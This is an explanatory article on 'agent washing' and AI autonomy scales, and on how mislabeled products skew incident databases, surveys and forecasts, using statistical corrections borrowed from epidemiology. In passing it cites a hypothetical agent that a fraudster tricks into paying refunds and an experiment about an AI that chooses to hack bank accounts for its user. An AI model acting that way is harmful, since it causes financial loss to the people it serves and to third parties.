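# How inflated labels for AI autonomy distort risk forecasts and incident statistics

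## Agents, autonomy and the labels put on products

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, over several steps, towards a goal the user has set. The tools are other software, such as a web browser, a payment service or a company's order database. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), the type of program behind ChatGPT. In the last few years, software companies have sold many products as "agents", including chatbots and automation scripts that fit the definition badly or not at all. Journalists repeat the label, as do the people who compile incident databases, run surveys and write forecasts. Estimates of how often agents cause harm, or how quickly firms adopt them, therefore depend partly on what companies choose to call their products.

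### One refund, four kinds of software

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop because a kettle arrived broken, and asks for the money back.

A chatbot can reply to the message, explain the refund policy and apologize, but someone at the shop still has to make the payment. In *What Is AI Agent Washing And Why Is It A Risk*, the business writer Bernard Marr points out that many "AI customer service agents" are chatbots of this kind.

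Robotic process automation (RPA) repeats steps that a programmer specified in advance. For example, it might copy the order number from a web form into the accounting program and press the refund button, but do nothing if the customer sends an email instead of filling in the form.

A scripted workflow may use an LLM, but a programmer has set the order of the steps in advance. For example, the model classifies an email as a refund request, ordinary code looks up the order and checks its date, and a second call to the model drafts the reply.

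An agent receives the goal of settling the complaint and chooses the steps. It looks up the order, finds that the customer bought two kettles, asks which one broke, reads the policy, issues the refund and checks that the payment went through.

The distinction between workflows and agents comes from *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic. In a workflow, prewritten code directs the model, while in an agent, the model directs its own process. The technical difference can be small, since an agent is usually just an LLM that uses tools in a loop and receives the result of each action before taking the next. Schluntz and Zhang report that some Anthropic customers use "agent" for fully autonomous systems, while others use it for systems that follow a predefined workflow.

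The line between agents and chatbots has blurred too. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), a paper on AI in social science, describes the difference as architectural, with a chatbot answering one query, keeping no memory and using no tools. That fits the chatbots of 2022 better than those of 2026, since ChatGPT now searches the web, runs code and remembers earlier conversations. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) offer a more practical test with four properties. The user and the system divide decisions between them; the system acts in an environment rather than only producing text; it works through several steps, each informed by the last; and the user can supervise, interrupt and repair the work. They require "at least some" of these properties but don't specify how many.

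### Autonomy is partly a setting

Autonomy is how much a system does between points of human involvement. It comes in degrees, and the model inside a product does not determine it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A simple agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day without supervision, while a much more capable one may ask its user before every action.

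To show this, they hold the model, the tools, the computer and the request constant and change only the user's role. In each case the user wants help researching how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. This thought experiment makes the five levels concrete.

| Level | Role of the user | How the research request proceeds | Products placed here in June 2025 |
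|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarizes on request | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work; the user can take over at any time | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for the user's preferences and expertise; the user can request changes but may have no way to take over | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
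| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and returns only when it hits a blockage, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off | Devin, Manus |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers the finished report; the user can read the log or press the emergency stop | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

The name "Copilot" appears at two different levels, which suggests that a brand name is an unreliable guide to autonomy. Risk also doesn't rise by a fixed amount with each level. Feng and colleagues describe a level 4 agent that can earn money once its user clicks "approve", and a level 5 agent that can do so without a click. In practice the two are about equally risky.

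Some evidence from actual use supports treating autonomy as separate from capability. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by Claude Code, its programming agent, had grown from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January (measured at the 99.9th percentile). The increase was smooth across the releases of new models. If capability alone had driven it, each release should have produced a jump. Anthropic elsewhere attributes an agent's behavior to the combination of the model, the harness (the software that runs the model), the tools and the environment. Whoever deploys the product often controls the last two.

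The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy does not completely separate it from capability. An evaluator runs the agent alone, then adds human help round by round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least help needed to reach that rate determines the agent's autonomy level. But an agent can fail without help either because its developer built in an approval step or because the model is not good enough, and it gets the same level in both cases.

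### Scales borrowed from cars

Several agent scales derive from, or at least resemble, the one that engineers use for cars. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels: none (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full (5). The level applies to the feature engaged at a given moment, so a car with several features has no single level. It also depends on the role that the design assigns to the human rather than on what the human actually does, so someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still counts as the driver.

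SAE International revised the standard in 2021 partly because people misread it. According to Autovista24's *Levels of autonomy refined to prevent misinterpretation* (2021), Levels 1 and 2 became "driver-support systems", and only Levels 3 to 5 were still called automated driving. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), one of the people behind the standard rejected "Level 2-Plus" and conceded that the levels are a convention that could have been drawn differently; they are useful because they give everyone a shared convention.

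AI agents have no such shared convention. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, compares the competing scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the driving levels directly. Morris and colleagues instead rank the AI's roles, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Only the top level of that scale is called "agent". "Consultant" describes the AI's role at level 2, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for the user's role at level 3. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organization, has four levels, from a system that only recommends to one that acts with no human involved.

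Another scale, by Mirsky, runs from 0 to 5. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places its own test systems, which sent email, ran commands on a computer and managed files, at level 2 on this scale because they could not reliably recognize when a task was beyond them. A scale based on user involvement could well rate the same systems higher. A database entry of "level 2" therefore means little unless the compilers name the scale.

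### The dispute over the word

Complaints about the word "agent" are older than LLMs. In 1995 the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings warned that it might become a "noise term". Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that this has happened. Bent's examples include two papers from the same conference with "agents" in their titles. One links several LLMs together to make medical decisions, and the other trains programs to play hide and seek. Researchers cannot compare such systems or reproduce results across them, and the confusion passes from company blogs to newspapers and then to policy.

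Bent proposes minimum requirements for calling a system an agent, and a graded scale for systems that meet them. An agent must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals by planning over several steps, and keep some record of the state of its environment between interactions. The scale covers five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behavior, temporal coherence, learning, and autonomy. Simple chatbots fail all three requirements, while an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner qualifies as an agent. An LLM with tools is a borderline case that depends on how its developers built it, so a product description alone is often not enough to classify it.

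Others see no sharp line between agents and other systems. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher whom Bent cites among the opponents, describes a gray zone between prompting a model once, which is clearly not an agent, and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many rounds, which clearly is. On this view, a strict boundary would exclude useful work in between. *Agents of Chaos* leaves the question open and adopts a working definition. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, takes a middle position close to Bent's. It lists five elements that any agent must have and treats everything above that minimum as a matter of degree.

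Inria (2026), the French national institute for computer science, compared definitions of "agentic AI" and found that all of them stress some autonomy in reaching a goal and coordination among several agents and with their environment. This suggests that the confusion may be overstated, but there is less agreement once neighboring terms are included. OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) separates "AI agents" from "agentic AI". The OECD's companion post, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, explains that "agentic AI" generally refers to several coordinated agents that work for long periods with little supervision. Anthropic uses "agentic systems" as the broad term and includes scripted workflows in it. A survey that asks firms whether they use "agentic AI" could therefore cover a small class of systems or a very large one, depending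 on how the term is read. Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined eleven regulatory and industry definitions and found that they repeatedly confuse what a model can do with how the system around it works.

The compendium by Lassiter and Bent, the most recent overview, finds no widely accepted definition of "agent" as of September 2026. It shares an author with the dilution paper, so it is not an independent assessment of that paper. OpenAI defines agents by the result, as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by who controls the process. A scripted workflow that handles the kettle refund from start to finish would meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

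The graded view does not help much with counting agent incidents, though it is probably right as a description of software. A count needs a cut-off, and if the definition does not include one, each person who codes an incident will use their own, often without noticing. In *Building effective agents*, a short comment on Anthropic's guide, the programmer Simon Willison complains that most people who say "agents" assume that everyone else shares their definition. For a forecaster, it matters more that somebody has published the cut-off and kept it fixed than that it is philosophically correct.

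### What a label can describe

Agent washing means selling an existing assistant, chatbot or scripted tool as an agent without adding substantial autonomy. The research firm Gartner (2025) used the term in June 2025 for vendors who rebrand old products, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agent vendors were real. Two months later Gartner (2025) described "agentwashing" as the common misconception of referring to assistants as agents. This second usage can describe an honest mistake, whereas the first implies a seller who stands to gain from the label.

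Label inflation is the wider problem of using a label that implies more autonomy than a system has, or than it used in a given case, whatever the intention. Its causes include agent washing and reporters writing "agent" out of habit.

A label can describe at least three things, and whether it is inflated depends on which one it describes. The first is the most autonomy a vendor advertises. Shome and colleagues collected 102 products marketed as agents and coded the claims in the marketing material, deliberately without checking whether each product had the four properties. Their collection is good evidence of what the industry promises, but it can't show whether the products deliver it.

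A label may also describe a product as a particular customer has configured it. Feng and colleagues propose certificates from an outside body stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Giving the agent a new tool could invalidate its certificate.

The label may instead describe what the product did in one event. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 487 publicly disclosed events and records what part the AI system played in each. It requires a source and a supporting quotation for every entry, and marks as missing whatever the source does not establish.

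### From sales page to forecast

A hypothetical software firm sells online shops a product called Tansy, which its sales page describes as an "autonomous agent that resolves refunds end to end". Tansy can do this if a shop gives it access to payments, so the label accurately describes the most it can do. A buyer can check the claim with a trial run. An auditor could also read the code that runs the model. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring autonomy this way, without running the agent.

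The first shop does not let Tansy make payments. Tansy drafts replies and suggests refund amounts, and clerks make the payments. One weekend it suggests refunding $300 for a $30 kettle, and the clerks pay 300 such refunds. The permission settings would show that Tansy could not pay anyone, and the payment log would show the clerks' names. A reporter who sees neither uses the vendor's term for the product and writes that an AI agent gave away $90,000. Asking the shop who made the payments would have corrected the story.

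A database curator then files the story as an agent incident. The error can spread because the databases are not independent of one another. According to Kumar and colleagues, the AI Incident Database groups public reports, the OECD's incident monitor clusters news stories, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker re-annotates records from the AI Incident Database. One headline can enter all three collections, which will then appear to confirm each other. The curator could still catch the mistake by recording who acted. The shop's weekend belongs in the separate category that Kumar and colleagues keep for events in which a human acted on the output of an AI system. That category holds 36 of their 487 records.

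A second shop lets Tansy pay refunds of up to $50 without approval, and a fraudster tricks it into paying 200 of them. This shop calls Tansy its "chat assistant", the local paper reports a chatbot glitch, and the curator files the story under chatbots, even though Tansy was acting autonomously. The database now holds one agent incident from the two shops, which is the correct total, but it attributes that incident to the first shop instead of the second.

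Next, an analyst counts the entries tagged "agent" and publishes a yearly total. The total doesn't show the individual labels, but the analyst can check a random subset of entries (a validation sample) by hand against the original sources and report how many labels were wrong.

Once a forecaster extends the yearly totals into the future, the last thing to check is the forecast's wording, which can greatly change the meaning of the prediction. In June 2025 Gartner predicted that 33% of enterprise software applications would include "agentic AI" by 2028. In August it predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include "task-specific AI agents" by the end of 2026. Either Gartner sharply raised its expectations within two months, or the second category is much looser than the first. A reader who treats the two terms as synonyms cannot tell which.

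## How wrong labels change a count and a trend

Counting everything tagged "agent" is like counting the positive results of a screening test. Some real agents lack the tag, like the copy of Tansy that a shop called its "chat assistant", and some chatbots have it wrongly. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen called the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is, and showed how to adjust it for both kinds of error.

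### What a label catches and what it misses

Sensitivity is the share of real agents that carry the label, and specificity is the share of other products that don't. A count based on the label depends on both. If vendors called every product an agent, sensitivity would be 100% and specificity would be 0%.

In an illustrative catalog of 1,000 software products, 50 are real agents. If the "agent" label has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it correctly identifies 45 of the 50 agents but also wrongly marks 95 of the 950 other products as agents.

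| Illustrative catalog | Labeled "agent" | Not labeled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real agents | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other products | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

So 14% of the catalog appears to be agents, when the true share is 5%. Only 45 of the 140 labeled products are agents, which gives the label a precision of 32%. The label correctly classifies 90% of agents and 90% of non-agents, but about two-thirds of the products that carry it are not agents, because chatbots and scripts far outnumber agents in the catalog.

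The same reasoning works for any catalog. Let p be the true share of agents, q the share that carries the label, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Real agents contribute Se × p to the labeled share. Other products make up 1 − p of the catalog, and a fraction 1 − Sp of them get the label by mistake. Therefore

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

and precision is the part of q that comes from real agents, or Se × p ÷ q. Both formulas are textbook material, set out for example in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*.

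The formula for precision includes p, so precision measured in one collection may not hold in another. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a single detector had an average precision of 95.5% on two datasets in which true cases made up 82% and 100% of the items. On a third dataset, where they made up 10.5%, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula had predicted. Similarly, checking the word "agent" in a list of coding tools, many of which really are agents, tells us little about its precision in a list of customer-service software.

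Missed agents can equal or outnumber false labels. If labeling is correct for 90% of agents and 90% of other products, the two errors cancel when half the products are agents. Above that share, the label undercounts: if 80% of products were agents, only 74% would carry it. The errors also nearly cancel in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, where 26.1% of add-ons were flagged and the corrected figure is 26.5%. Label inflation therefore distorts a count most when real agents are rare, and unlabeled agents matter more as real agents become common.

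### Why steady error flattens growth

If the number of real agents in the illustrative catalog doubles to 100 while sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%, then 90 of the agents and 90 of the 900 other products carry the label, for a total of 180. The labeled share of the catalog rises from 14% to 18%, so the number of labeled products grows by only 29% even though the number of real agents doubled.

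Most of the original 14% consisted of false labels, and those did not grow. They even shrank a little, because there were fewer non-agents left to mislabel. Subtracting the formula for one year from the formula for the next removes the constant part:

change in q = (Se + Sp − 1) × change in p

With both measures at 0.9, the multiplier is 0.8, so a true rise of 5 percentage points looks like a rise of 4. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives the same result for the difference between two samples. In econometrics, Meyer and Mittag's *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* (2014) describes an earlier proof that if the two error probabilities are constant and add up to less than one, misclassification shrinks every measured effect by this factor without changing its sign.

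Mislabeling distorts the growth rate (29% instead of 100%) far more than the difference (4 points instead of 5) because the label's specificity is imperfect, meaning that some systems labeled as agents are not agents. If the label missed half of all agents but was never applied to anything else, the labeled share would rise from 2.5% to 5%. That is half the true share, but the growth rate would still be correct. A forecaster who cares mainly about growth should therefore worry more about chatbots sold as agents than about agents sold as chatbots, as long as both error rates stay constant.

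Health researchers apply this correction to real yearly data. Canada's diabetes surveillance used administrative records that missed about 20% of people with diabetes and wrongly counted about 2% of everyone else as having it. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Validation Studies on a Diabetes Case Definition* corrected each year's figure from 2002/3 to 2006/7 by subtracting 2.1 percentage points and dividing by 0.802. With this correction, a hypothetical reported rise from 6% to 8% would become a rise from 4.9% to 7.4%, which is growth of about one-half instead of one-third. The method assumes that the records had the same error rates every year.

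### When the label itself drifts

That assumption is hard to defend for a word like "agent", which vendors adopted quickly. When the use of a label changes, its sensitivity and specificity change too, and the trend in the labels can differ from the real trend in either direction.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that vendors label 1,000 products as agents one year and 2,000 the next. If hand checks find that 10% are real agents in the first year and 40% in the second, the number of real agents has risen eightfold, from 100 to 800. If the percentages are instead 40% and then 10%, the number has halved, from 400 to 200. The label count doubles in both cases, so it can't show whether the number of real agents rose or fell.

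*Reporting incidence from a surveillance system with an operational case definition* describes an established method in disease surveillance, which multiplies a count by the share confirmed in a random sample. This removes false positives but doesn't add the real agents that the label missed. If the label was applied to half of all real agents in the first year and 80% in the second, corrected counts of 100 and 800 mean there were 200 agents and then 1,000, so the rise was fivefold rather than eightfold.

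The formula for q implies that a small change in specificity can create a false trend or hide a real one. If the true share stays at 5% but specificity falls from 90% to 80%, as it might once "agent" becomes fashionable in marketing, the labeled share rises from 14% to 23.5%. If the true share instead doubles to 10% while vendors grow more careful and specificity improves to 95%, the labeled share falls from 14% to 13.5%.

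Autism statistics in Denmark are an example of drift. The country changed its diagnostic criteria in 1994, and in 1995 its health registries began to include outpatients. In *Explaining the Increase in the Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, Hansen, Schendel and Parner (2015) followed all 677,915 children born alive in Denmark from 1980 through 1991. They attributed 33% of the rise in reported autism to the new criteria, 42% to the inclusion of outpatients and 60% to the two together. The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 87%, so the size of the combined effect is uncertain even with complete national records. A change in labeling can make a trend misleading even when it makes each year's count more accurate, as the outpatient data surely did by adding real cases that the registries used to miss.

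Hansen and colleagues also knew the dates on which the rules changed, an advantage that anyone studying AI agents lacks. Gradual drift is harder to prove. *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder*, a review that argues for "diagnostic drift", concedes that it remains difficult to demonstrate directly.

An analyst without dates can still estimate how much drift it would take to produce a trend on its own. *Counting drugs to understand the disease* did this for diabetes, where new cases among women rose by about 4.8% a year between 1994 and 2003. Better detection could account for that rise only if the share of cases detected had grown by about half over the period, and the trend remained even under changes in detection described in the paper as unrealistically large. Other trends are more sensitive to error. In British data on HIV patients recorded as never treated, drug resistance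 peaked at 11.3% in 2002 and fell to 7.0% by 2007, but *Effect of misclassification of antiretroviral treatment status* found that the trend changed as the assumed rate of wrongly recorded patients increased. For agent counts, the analyst can test whether a plausible fall in specificity could produce the whole rise. With a starting share of 14%, as above, a fall of ten percentage points is enough to produce a rise of two-thirds.

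### Working back to the true share

If sensitivity and specificity are known, the formula for q can be solved for p:

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which subtracts the false labels expected if there were no agents and then scales up what is left. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction when a language model does the sorting, so the correction is relevant to any incident collection sorted that way.

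The corrected share of firms that use agents can depend heavily on specificity, the percentage of firms without agents that correctly say they have none. In an illustrative survey, 23% of firms say that they use agents, and the question identifies 95% of the firms that really do. If specificity is 90%, the corrected share is 0.13 ÷ 0.85, or about 15%. If specificity is 80%, it is 0.03 ÷ 0.75, or 4%.

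At a specificity of 77% the estimate reaches zero, and at 75% it is about −3%. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains, the estimate is negative whenever the observed share is lower than the false-positive rate, 1 − Sp. It exceeds 100% when the observed share is higher than the sensitivity. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) treat such results as evidence that one of the error rates is wrong for this population, because no true share could have produced the observed figure with those rates. Sampling error can have the same effect when the samples are small. If a label is applied to agents and non-agents at the same rate, the estimator's denominator is zero and the data provide no information about p.

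Even when a corrected estimate is a possible value, it may be too imprecise to use. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. A separate validation study estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

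The same imbalance affects anyone who validates a label for something rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that estimating a low false-positive rate requires many checked negatives. To measure a specificity of about 98% to within one percentage point, a checker needs roughly 750 items that are not agents. Checking only the items that carry the label gives precision but leaves sensitivity and specificity unknown. Poor labels increase the number of checks needed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the variance grows with the inverse square of sensitivity + specificity − 1, so the standard error becomes four times as large when that quantity falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

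### Reporting a range

When nobody has measured the error rates well, it is more honest to report a range than a single corrected figure. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, call it "misguided" to report point estimates that rest on poorly justified assumptions. They prefer to start from weak assumptions that most people would accept and work out every value compatible with those assumptions and the data.

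Suppose the illustrative survey's sensitivity is known only to be between 85% and 95%, and its specificity between 80% and 90%. The estimate is lowest, at 4%, with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and highest, at 17%, with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The survey's raw figure of 23% is above this range, so it is too high, although the bounds don't determine the correct figure. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) derives bounds for the case in which a researcher knows only an upper limit on each error rate.

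Bounds calculated from real data can be very wide. By April 6, 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population for the coronavirus, and Manski and Molinari could say only that between 0.1% and 51.7% of the population had been infected. Wide bounds can still rule out some values. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died, but the bounds put the death rate among all infected people at no more than 8.6%.

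To bound infection prevalence, Manski and Molinari assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative test results were correct. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objects that this partly assumes the answer. It implies that at least 10% of negative results are wrong, so some people must be infected even when every test comes back negative. It also allows up to 40% to be wrong, so no data could bring the upper bound on prevalence below 40%. Stoye instead bounds sensitivity, the share of infected people who test positive, which does not directly limit how common the disease is. An analyst of agents should likewise make assumptions about how often vendors label real agents as agents, rather than about how many unlabeled products are in fact agents.

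If labeling accuracy drifts between years, even the direction of a trend can be uncertain. In the earlier example, the labeled share rose from 14% to 18%. Suppose sensitivity is known to be 90% and specificity is somewhere between 86% and 95%. If specificity was the same in both years, the true share rose, whatever the exact value. If specificity could differ between the years, the true share was anywhere from 0% to 10.6% in the first year and from 5.3% to 15.3% in the second, so it may have halved. An incident rate is even harder to estimate, because its denominator, the number of agents in use, usually depends on labels as well.

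### When harm affects the label

So far the label has been equally reliable for harmless and harmful events. Epidemiologists call this non-differential misclassification. It usually makes the difference between two groups look smaller than it is, though the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes "some exceptions". In differential misclassification, the error rate depends on the outcome, and the bias can make the difference look larger or smaller, as *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* explains.

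Suppose that reporters are more likely to write "autonomous agent" when an incident is seriously harmful. In an illustrative set of 1,000 incidents, 200 involve real agents and 800 do not. Serious harm occurs in 5% of the agent incidents and 10% of the others. Reporters correctly label 90% of the agent incidents. They also wrongly apply the label to 30% of the seriously harmful incidents that involve no agent, and to 5% of the rest.

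| Illustrative incidents | Number | Seriously harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real agents | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Everything else | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Labeled "agent" | 240 | 33 | 14% |
| Not labeled | 760 | 57 | 7.5% |

The labels make agents look nearly twice as dangerous as other systems, when they are actually half as dangerous. If reporters had mislabeled other systems as agents 5% of the time regardless of the outcome, 6% of the incidents labeled as involving agents and 10% of the rest would have been harmful, which is close to the true rates.

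Economists have described such reversals in welfare data. Up to half of the Americans who receive food stamps don't report them in surveys. *On the Estimation of Treatment Effects with Endogenous Misreporting* (Nguimkeu, Denteh and Tchernis, 2017) shows that if overweight recipients are more likely than other recipients to report their benefits correctly, food stamps can appear to cause obesity even if they reduce it.

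It is uncertain whether harm makes people quicker to see autonomy in an AI system. In the experiments of *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009), participants who received an unusually bad offer in a bargaining game more often believed it came from a person rather than a computer. Participants also suspected outside interference more often when they lost a gamble than when they won. This suggests that people look for an agent behind bad events, but the agent they found in the bargaining game was human, which would shift blame away from software.

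In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts to make money for its user. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's causal role at 82 out of 100 and the AI's at 62. When the AI had chosen the method itself, the ratings were 51 for the user and 80 for the AI. People evidently respond to autonomy when a story spells it out, which news stories seldom do. Every version of the story ended in financial loss, so the experiment can't show whether the loss itself affected the judgments. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) varied the outcome and found that people blamed an AI less, and credited it with less knowledge, when it caused harm than when it avoided harm by luck. Blame is not the same as a label in a database, but this result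 is a reason not to assume that the bias must exaggerate the danger of agents. Companies also have reasons to describe a harmful failure as a chatbot glitch, which would understate that danger.

The remedy is to estimate error rates separately for harmful and harmless events. In the illustrative incidents, 33 of the 90 harmful ones carry the label, or 37%. Correcting this share with the average specificity across all incidents (92.5%) only lowers it to 35%. Using the specificity for harmful incidents alone (70%) gives 11%, the true figure. When Meyer and Mittag compared survey answers about food stamps with official records, corrections that wrongly assumed error was unrelated to people's characteristics made the bias worse in every case they examined. A random sample of all incidents may contain too few serious ones to estimate their error rates, so a curator validating labels would do better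 to draw a separate random sample from the serious incidents.

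## Product checks, enforcement cases and experiments on labels

To correct a count of agents, an analyst needs to know how often vendors mislabel products as agents. The best-known figure is Gartner's June 2025 estimate that about 130 of the "thousands" of agentic AI vendors are genuine. The label would be wrong for 93.5% of vendors if "thousands" means 2,000, and for 98.7% if it means 10,000.

### An estimate without a method

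Gartner doesn't explain in its press release how it arrived at its figure of 130 genuine vendors. It doesn't list the vendors or give a test they had to pass, beyond a reference to "substantial agentic capabilities". The only data described in the release come from a January 2025 poll that asked 3,412 webinar attendees how much their organizations had invested in agentic AI, which has no bearing on how many vendors are genuine. Gartner refers its clients to a separate report for more detail.

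The missing criteria matter because Gartner may have defined an agent strictly. In the same release, its analyst Anushree Verma argued that current models were not mature enough to achieve complex business goals autonomously or follow nuanced instructions over time. If Gartner counted vendors as "real" only when their software could do those things, few would have qualified in mid-2025, however honestly they described their products. Software that chooses its own steps to settle a complaint about a broken kettle is an agent, but it might well have fallen short of that standard.

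The estimate also counts vendors rather than products or users. A company that sells one true agent and nine renamed chatbots presumably counts as real. If the 130 include the largest software companies, they could supply most of the "agents" people use, and a typical customer's chance of having a real one would be much higher than the ratio. The ratio gives only the label's precision, not its sensitivity or specificity.

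Gartner has a financial interest in the estimate because it sells research and advice to companies that buy technology, and a market full of fakes gives those companies a reason to pay for advice. The release that contains the estimate also promotes a client report, a free guide and five conferences. The estimate could still be right, and Gartner's analysts may have examined more products than anyone else. But Gartner hasn't published its method, so nobody outside the firm can tell whether the estimate is a careful count or a rough guess.

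Four days later, Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) repeated the figure, again without giving a method. A dozen articles repeating it would still give a forecaster only one estimate.

The figure of 130 vendors is also too old to use for late 2026. In August 2025, Gartner forecast that the share of enterprise applications with task-specific agents would rise to 40%, from less than 5% at the time. Even if that forecast was far too high, the figure describes a market that Gartner expected to change drastically within a year and a half.

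In May 2026, Gartner (2026) issued a narrower warning about supply-chain planning software, which helps companies decide what to make, store and ship. According to its analyst Jan Snoeckx, most of the "agentic" features on sale interpret questions, make recommendations and hold conversations, without fundamentally changing how companies make decisions. This time Gartner published a standard for truly autonomous planning software, which would generate plans, select the best one and carry it out without human intervention. Most products don't meet that standard, and Gartner says any vendor that promises such end-to-end autonomy before 2027 is overstating what is possible.

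Gartner's warning gives no count of products, and its standard is full autonomy, which software doesn't need to qualify as an agent. Gartner considers current agents suitable for high-volume, medium-complexity planning tasks where mistakes have minor consequences. Software that adjusts a warehouse's reorder settings could therefore fail the standard and still be an agent. The warning is decent evidence that vendors in this market exaggerate autonomy, but it gives little indication of how many of their products contain no agent at all.

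### The AI Agent Index

Academic researchers have taken nearly the opposite approach, applying detailed public criteria to a small number of products. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, required every system to meet four conditions as of December 31, 2025:

- It reaches at least level 2 (user as collaborator) on the five-level scale of user involvement.
- It can pursue a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, making at least three tool calls on its own.
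- It can change things on a computer, rather than only read them, and it chooses which tools to use.
- It can handle vague instructions and adapt to related tasks.

A system also had to be prominent, for example by drawing 10,000 online searches or having a developer worth at least $1 billion. It had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills, and suitable for general tasks.

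Of 95 candidates, 30 qualified. This 32% can't be read as the share of supposed agents that are real, because Staufer and colleagues don't report which condition each of the other 65 failed, and some failed for reasons unrelated to autonomy. They excluded GitHub Copilot because it only does coding, although its agent is at level 3 on the scale they use. The candidates were also not a random sample of marketed products. The researchers found them by asking AI research tools for agents that were "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots", which probably removed many false agents before the count began. They also consulted an online directory of more than 600 "agentic" products. Checking a random sample from that directory against the four conditions would have measured how often the label is accurate there.

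The history of the AI Agent Index is a small example of label drift. The first edition, compiled between August 2024 and January 2025, covered 67 systems. The second covered fewer than half as many because the researchers tightened their criteria, so a chart of the two editions would show the number of agents falling while developers were releasing them faster than ever.

Autonomy differs greatly between types of product:

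| Type of product | Systems | Usual autonomy levels | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1–3 | 42 of 96 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 | 24 of 40 |
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 1–2 while a customer builds the agent, 3–5 once it runs | 69 of 104 |

Autonomy also differs within a single product. Claude Code behaves much like a chatbot (level 1) in its planning mode, but reaches level 4 when the user lets it act without asking. The business platform HubSpot Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but a customer can set up level 5 agents that start automatically and run in the background. For platforms of this kind, Staufer and colleagues rated the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up, so their levels are closer to a maximum than to an average. An incident coder who looked up Breeze and entered "level 5"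 would overstate the agent's autonomy in any incident at a company that had kept the default.

The researchers based the ratings on public documents, websites and demonstrations, and ran no experiments on the products. They invited every developer to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, with substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. If a vendor's manual exaggerates what the product can do alone, the rating is likely to be exaggerated too.

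Developers disclose even less about safety, where 135 of 240 fields are blank. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* adds that 13 of the agents have "frontier levels" of autonomy, and that only four of those have a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. For many enterprise products, Staufer and colleagues could not establish whether customers can monitor individual runs. Without a record of each run, it may be impossible to tell after an accident whether the software or an employee took the harmful step.

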